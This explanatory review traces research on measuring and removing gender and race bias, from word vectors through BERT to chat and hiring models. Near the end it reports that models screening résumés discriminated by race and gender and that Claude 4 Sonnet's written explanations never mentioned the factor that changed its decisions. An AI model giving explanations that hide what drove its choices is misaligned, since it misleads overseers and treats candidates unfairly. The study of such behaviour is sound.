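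Ravfogel and colleagues labelled 7,500 GloVe words as male-biased, 7,500 as female-biased and 7,500 as neutral, according to their position between "he" and "she". Before iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a linear classifier separated the male-biased words from the female-biased ones with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. The number of directions removed does not fully explain the drop, since ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the directions of ten hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%.

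A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. This is possible because a network can separate groups that no straight line can. For example, if female words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and male words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), a network can classify every word correctly by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign. Much of the old pattern among neighbouring words also remained. For professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the gender of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

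Results for nonlinear classifiers also vary between studies. Ravfogel and colleagues reported that the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used scored at chance after INLP. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) used the same type on the same word data and recovered gender with 94.4% accuracy. One failed attempt to recover gender is therefore weak evidence that it has been removed. Iskander and colleagues' own method replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural network and moves each vector to a point where the network rates both genders as equally likely. This reduced accuracy to 69.9%, still well above chance.

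Ravfogel and colleagues also tested INLP on a practical task, predicting people's occupations from short online biographies. They used the 393,423 biographies, covering 28 professions, that were still available from a dataset built by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, including Adam Kalai of the 2016 team. For each profession, the measure of bias was the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. If it recognised 60% of female surgeons and 80% of male ones, the gap would be 0.20. The overall measure was the root mean square of these gaps, an average that gives large gaps more weight.

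INLP made the classifier considerably fairer, as measured by the average gap, but did not eliminate the gap. When the classifier used word vectors, the gap fell by about half, from 0.184 to 0.089, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0%. With simple word counts, the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose slightly. The results for a contextual language model resembled those for word vectors.

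### One projection or many

INLP unexpectedly raised the vectors' score on SimLex-999, a test of how well vectors match human judgments of word similarity, from 0.373 to 0.489. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) cast doubt on whether this improvement came from removing gender by comparing INLP with a much simpler method. They averaged the vectors of the female-biased words and those of the male-biased words separately, then removed the single direction between the two averages.

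One such projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.6%, a level that INLP took 14 rounds to reach. A neural network could still recover gender with 81.6% accuracy after the projection, compared with 85.0% after INLP. The projection also did less damage to the word vectors, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours checked (three for each of 40 random words), while INLP changed 43.

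Hard debiasing also removes a single direction, but it derives that direction from 20 gendered words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues derived theirs from 15,000 biased words, which is why their method works better. In the made-up example, the original vector for "nurse" minus the original vector for "surgeon" is (1, 1, 0). This includes the second coordinate, which is missing from the direction given by "she" and "he". Removing the (1, 1, 0) direction takes both "nurse" and "surgeon" to (0, 0, 0.707) in one step.

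To explain the SimLex result, they followed their single projection with 34 projections along random directions. The score rose to 0.478 on average, nearly the same as with INLP. Random directions alone raised it to 0.447. The improvement therefore came mostly from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. Random projections also reproduced much of INLP's apparent advantage on WEAT, the association test of Caliskan and her co-authors. WEAT is unreliable here, however, since Ravfogel's team found no significant associations after INLP, while Iskander's team found that all three they tested were still significant.

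Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed why methods should remove the difference between group averages. They proved that a linear classifier can do no better than ignore the vectors exactly when every group has the same average vector. The classifier's average score for a group depends only on that group's average vector, so equal average vectors give equal average scores, and any scatter around those scores can only add to the classifier's expected error. The projection of Haghighatkhah's team already meets this condition, but LEACE (Least-squares Concept Erasure) meets it with the smallest possible change to the vectors. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction linked to gender, and then undoes the rescaling.

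The proof applies to error measured with the smooth (convex) penalties that programs normally minimise in training. Other measures can still detect a difference. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the case of tests that rank people by score. Suppose nine women score 1, a tenth scores −9 and every man scores 0. Women and men have the same average score, but the woman ranks higher in 90% of pairs of one woman and one man.

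Belrose and colleagues repeated the biography test with vectors from BERT, a contextual model. LEACE reduced the average gap between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But the gap rose to 0.158 when they retrained the occupation classifier on the edited vectors. A likely reason is that LEACE equalised women and men across the whole dataset rather than within each profession, so gender could still be detected among the nurses or the surgeons. Ravfogel's team had foreseen this problem and trained each round of INLP for the biography test on a single, randomly chosen profession.

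### Recent studies of what remains

The original approach is still in use. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) examined it in three sets of word vectors, GloVe, word2vec and FastText. They applied principal component analysis to gendered pairs, as the 2016 paper had done, and removed the resulting directions one after another. The first direction accounted for about 48% of the variation among the pairs, and the first five for nearly 80%. Removing the first reduced direct bias almost to zero. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again. Each further removal moved the words further from their original positions and changed more of their neighbours.

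Direct bias was almost certain to drop, since it measures a word's position along a gender direction. The WEAT result is more informative, subject to the reservations above. It is consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that associations extend well beyond the main gender direction, and it suggests that removing more directions of the same kind is a poor remedy. Kresin and colleagues did not test directions learned from biased words, which were the source of the later methods' gains.

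Nonlinear methods have since come much closer to full removal. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained one network to remove gender from a vector and another to rebuild the original from the stripped vector and the person's gender. If the second network succeeds, the stripped vector must have kept everything else. On the BERT biographies, classifiers could then guess gender correctly only about 56% of the time, close to chance, but still identified the right profession about 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, profession accuracy was about 61% at the same level of gender removal.

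Simai and colleagues' proof that such a method can work perfectly assumes that gender is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and that when the two are not independent, no method can fully erase gender and fully preserve the rest. In the biographies, the share of women differs between professions, so a vector that identifies someone as a nurse also contains information about whether that person is likely to be a woman.

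## From word vectors to language models

Hard debiasing edits a table that stores one vector for each word, so a program can correct "nurse" once and the correction applies every time the word is used. Contextual models such as BERT have no single entry to correct, because they compute a new vector for a word each time it appears. In the sentence "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", the vector for "secretary" depends partly on the surrounding words, including "she". Besides stereotypes about secretaries, its gender information can reflect that this particular secretary is a woman, which a program needs in order to work out who made the mistake.

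The other parts of the 2016 method depend on a limited vocabulary too. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020), Liang, Li and colleagues pointed out that a dictionary can help to separate words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", from words that are not, such as "nurse". But nobody can list every sentence that is gendered by definition, such as "she gave birth to me", or find all the sentence pairs that equalizing would have to make symmetric. Retraining on better text is also harder. One machine can retrain word2vec in a few hours, while training BERT took hundreds of machines several weeks.

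### Gender in ELMo

Kai-Wei Chang, who worked on the 2016 paper, was among the first to look for gender bias in a contextual model. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019), he, Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined ELMo, which was trained on about a billion words of text. Male pronouns appeared 5.3 million times in that text and female pronouns 1.6 million times. Female pronouns made up about 31% of the pronouns that occurred with stereotypically female occupations and 16% of those with stereotypically male ones.

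To find gender in the vectors, the researchers took 400 sentences containing a gendered word, replaced that word with its counterpart of the other gender, and measured how the vectors for occupations changed. The 2016 paper had used principal component analysis on pairs such as "she" and "he" and found one main direction. Here the same method found two. One separated male from female contexts and the other separated occupations such as "lawyer" from those such as "nurse", so removing a single direction would miss part of the pattern.

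They then added ELMo to a pronoun-resolution program and tested it on WinoBias, the collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. On sentences that require understanding the meaning, the gap between scores on the two kinds was 29.6 points, compared with 26.6 with GloVe alone. The paper's introduction describes the disparity as "nearly 30% higher" than with GloVe, but the increase in these figures is 3 points. On sentences where grammar is enough to identify the answer, ELMo reduced the gap from 13.5 points to 7.1.

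Replacing the GloVe part of the program's input with hard-debiased vectors cut the 29.6-point gap to 14.3. Averaging ELMo's vectors for each test sentence and its gender-swapped copy reduced it further, to 11.1. The gap fell the most, to 1.0, when the researchers left ELMo unchanged and added gender-swapped copies of the sentences from which the program learned to resolve pronouns. This suggests that much of the bias in this task depended on how the program learned to use the vectors. The imbalance in ELMo's training text is a plausible source of the rest, but the researchers did not retrain ELMo on balanced text to check.

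### Association tests for sentences

WEAT, the association test of Caliskan and her co-authors, needs one vector per word. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted it by placing each word in bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there". The resulting Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) compares the vectors for whole sentences using WEAT's formulas.

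Simple averages of GloVe vectors still associated male names with careers and female names with family, with an effect size of 1.74. The same test gave 0.08 for BERT, 0.35 for GPT and −0.38 for ELMo, none of them statistically significant. May and colleagues warned against concluding that the newer models were less biased, because their test can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

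Other results suggested that the test itself was unreliable. The test for associating men with mathematics and women with the arts should agree with the one that replaces mathematics with science, because the two associations are so similar. For BERT, however, the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. For GPT, the pattern was reversed, with p-values of 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues suggested that the bland sentences may not be as neutral as they look, or that the cosine may be a poor measure of similarity in these models.

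BERT offers another way to measure bias, because it learned by filling in words hidden from it. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, asked it for the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer". They divided this by the probability of "he" when "programmer" is hidden as well, which corrects for BERT's general preference for "he". The association is the logarithm of that ratio:

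association = log(P(he, given "programmer") / P(he, with "programmer" hidden))

The bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose the word "programmer" raises the probability of "he" from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of "she" from 0.2 to 0.1. The score is then log(1.2) − log(0.5), or about 0.9.

When tested on five of the original WEAT comparisons, this method found significant bias in all five, while WEAT applied to BERT's vectors found it in none. The difference between the methods is smaller than these results suggest. For European American and African American names, WEAT gave the larger effect size, 1.00 against 0.89, but few of the names were in BERT's vocabulary, which makes significance hard to reach. WEAT also found no significant bias in GloVe's vectors when it used the same shortened list.

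Kurita and colleagues also found that BERT associated 88.5% of the job titles in a sample of well-paid public employees more strongly with "he" than with "she". But it did the same for 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones. BERT's scores evidently leaned male in general, so the figure for well-paid jobs only partly reflects how BERT treated those jobs in particular.

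### Hard debiasing applied to sentences

Liang and colleagues explicitly extended the 2016 method to sentences with Sent-Debias. It starts with gendered pairs such as "man" and "woman" and collects real sentences containing these words from Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, dialogue from *Friends* and opinion videos. It copies each sentence with the gender swapped, runs both versions through the model and uses principal component analysis to find the directions that represent gender. It then subtracts those directions from any new sentence vector, as the neutralizing step did for words.

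The method has no equalizing step and treats every sentence as neutral. It therefore removes gender from "She gave birth to me" as well as from "That nurse is taking care of the patient", although Liang and colleagues agreed that the first sentence should keep it.

For BERT, the average size of the effect on six SEAT tests fell from 0.354 to 0.256. It fell only to 0.298 when the directions were found with bland sentences alone, so varied text helped a little. On one of the six tests, the effect grew in size, from 0.108 to −0.437. Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 92.7% to 89.1%. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) objected that the SEAT results for Sent-Debias were not statistically significant and so could not establish that bias had fallen.

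A broader comparison came from Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They tested Sent-Debias, INLP (which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it used) and three other methods. Besides SEAT, they used two sets of crowd-written examples, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped wording to an alternative. A model with no preference scores 50%. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. These are some of their results for gender:

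| Model and method | SEAT, average effect | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.3% | 57.3% | 4.5 |
| BERT with INLP | 0.204 | 57.3% | 51.2% | 6.2 |
| BERT with Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 59.4% | 52.3% | 4.5 |
| BERT with Self-Debias | not applicable | 59.3% | 52.3% | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.7% | 56.9% | 30.2 |
| GPT-2 with INLP | 0.119 | 60.2% | 53.4% | 42.5 |
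| GPT-2 with Sent-Debias | 0.251 | 56.1% | 56.1% | 65.5 |
| GPT-2 with Self-Debias | not applicable | 60.8% | 56.1% | 31.9 |

Sent-Debias and INLP, the two methods based on projection, did well at reducing gender bias in BERT. On GPT-2, a model that writes text one word at a time, Sent-Debias gave the best StereoSet score but more than doubled perplexity, meaning the model became much worse at predicting text. A model that chose words at random would score a perfect 50% on StereoSet, so part of the improvement may reflect damage to the model rather than less bias. Neither method was dependable beyond gender, and INLP raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 62.3% to 68.0%, further from the ideal of 50%.

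Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall because it also worked fairly consistently for race and religion. It prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, identifies which words become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the real answer, all without removing a direction. Since it changes only the output, it cannot help a program that uses the model's vectors for another task.

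Debiasing barely affected performance on a general set of language tasks once the models were trained further on those tasks. Meade and colleagues suspected that this training restores whatever useful information the methods remove. If so, it could restore the bias as well. Bias scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Liang's team and Meade's team both ran the six gender tests on the same basic version of BERT, yet their average scores before debiasing were 0.354 and 0.620, a difference larger than the change either team obtained with Sent-Debias.

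### Whether bias scores predict biased behaviour

All this work assumes that a lower bias score for the vectors means fairer software. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption directly in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They returned to ordinary word vectors, where the test is simplest, and made many versions with more or less bias. They did this either by changing how often sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" appeared in the training text, or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or farther apart in finished vectors. For each version, they compared the WEAT score with the performance gap between groups in pronoun resolution or hate-speech detection.

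WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with bias in applications. In English pronoun resolution, the correlation was moderate and positive for word2vec vectors, but there was none for vectors from fastText, which builds them from fragments of words. In English hate-speech detection, the correlation was positive with one way of changing the vectors and negative with the other. In Spanish hate-speech detection, WEAT scores had no positive correlation with gender bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure bias in the application itself.

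The researchers left hard debiasing out of the experiment because they expected it to improve WEAT scores without affecting applications, and because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it hardly changes a word's neighbours. The WinoBias results contradict that expectation, since hard-debiased GloVe vectors had already roughly halved the gap in pronoun resolution. The study is strong evidence against trusting WEAT to predict bias in applications, but it does not show that editing vectors is useless.

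In a direct reply, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reran the comparison with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests, so that WEAT and the tests measured the same bias. The correlation became moderate to high for pronoun resolution but stayed close to zero for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of zero, a gap of about 10 points remained in pronoun resolution.

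*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that bias scores for contextual models also depend on the data used to measure them. A bias score correlated strongly with application bias when both were measured on the same dataset, but hardly at all when the score was measured on WinoBias instead (r² = 0.025). A bias score can therefore be informative about a closely matched task, but is a poor guide to bias in other tasks.

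### Harm, and to whom

A lower score is also hard to interpret if nobody has explained what is wrong with a high one. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in NLP, 54 of them about embeddings. About 32% gave no ethical reason for their concern, and 16% had only a vague motive or none. As an example of vagueness, they cite May and colleagues' remark that biased embeddings implicate language software in "scaling up social injustice", which does not explain how.

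The survey distinguishes unfair distribution of jobs, credit and other goods from harm in how a system portrays people, such as stereotyping. Thirty papers mentioned unfair distribution as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many papers justified work on stereotyping by the harm that stereotypes might later cause, typically in résumé screening. As an example, Blodgett and colleagues quote the 2016 paper's warning that "blatantly sexist" embeddings risk introducing bias into real-world systems. They argue that stereotyping is itself harmful and that researchers should draw on social science and the people affected to say who it harms.

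The criticism is only partly fair to Bolukbasi and colleagues. They named a harm and its victims, women in computer science whose web pages a search engine would rank below men's, but they did not measure the harm. The later biography study by De-Arteaga, Kalai and others is one of the four papers that the survey credits with addressing unfair distribution.

### Chat models that pass explicit tests

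Bias in chat models is also difficult to measure, because companies train them to avoid open prejudice and often keep their vectors private. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai, Wang and colleagues therefore turned the association test into a written prompt. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. It cites the 2016 paper and WEAT as earlier uses of embeddings to measure implicit bias.

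The request gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asks it to write one of them beside each word in a list. Half the words are about home and half are about work. The score is the share of Julia's words that are about home plus the share of Ben's words that are about work, minus 1. A score of 1 means that all of Julia's words are about home and all of Ben's are about work, while a score of 0 means no association. If the shares are 3 in 7 and 6 in 7, the score is 0.29.

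Bai and colleagues gave 33,600 such prompts to eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 had done well on existing tests, correctly declining to guess 98% of the time when a question lacked the information needed for an answer. But in one typical response to the new prompts, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

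In a companion test, language models made decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. This partly answers Goldfarb-Tarrant's team, but the design made a link more likely. GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairings could influence its decision. Bai and colleagues also reported that their score predicted decisions better than embeddings did, but those embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, not GPT-4.

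A later study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, used a word-association test on medical topics and found an average bias score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. The study suggests that more capable models learn deeper stereotypes, though a small model may also score low because it follows the instructions less consistently. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that letting models reason before they answer reduces implicit bias in some cases but not all.

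*Aligned but Blind* (2025), by Sun, Mao, Bai and colleagues, reported that training models to be well behaved can strengthen these associations, because it makes the models less likely to register race at all. The finding recalls Caliskan and her co-authors' 2016 warning that awareness is better than blindness.

### Removing race and gender inside a hiring model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the opposite approach, making a model blind to race and gender when it makes a decision. They asked models to screen real résumés that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender. When instructed not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models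 consistently favoured Black and female candidates despite the same instruction, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations, the vectors that a model computes at each layer as it reads. For race, they averaged the activations for White and for Black candidates in a separate set of artificial examples, took the difference, and adjusted it for how much each coordinate normally varies. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction u. At every layer and every word, they replaced the activation v with

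new v = v − (v · u − b) u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If the averages are 5 and 3, every activation's position along u becomes 4. With b = 0, the formula is the same as the 2016 paper's neutralizing step before rescaling. The researchers had tried this simpler version, but it left some models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced bias to below 2.5 points in every case and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni group, such as that of Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B). The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to openly available models. Their résumé task also lacked detailed job descriptions and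 covered only two races and two genders.

Karvonen and Marks cite the 2016 paper for showing that embeddings contain social bias. They credit their method instead to INLP, LEACE and recent work on steering language models, though it closely resembles hard debiasing. They also measure the method's effect on simulated hiring decisions, a test missing from the 2016 paper.

The direction of the bias is harder to reconcile with earlier work. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for an executive post and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. They asked it to choose between two people, while Karvonen and Marks had models judge one résumé at a time, under instructions not to discriminate. Bai's team found less bias when GPT-4 judged people individually. The two studies also tested different models, so both results may be right, but neither shows which groups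 a given hiring system would favour.
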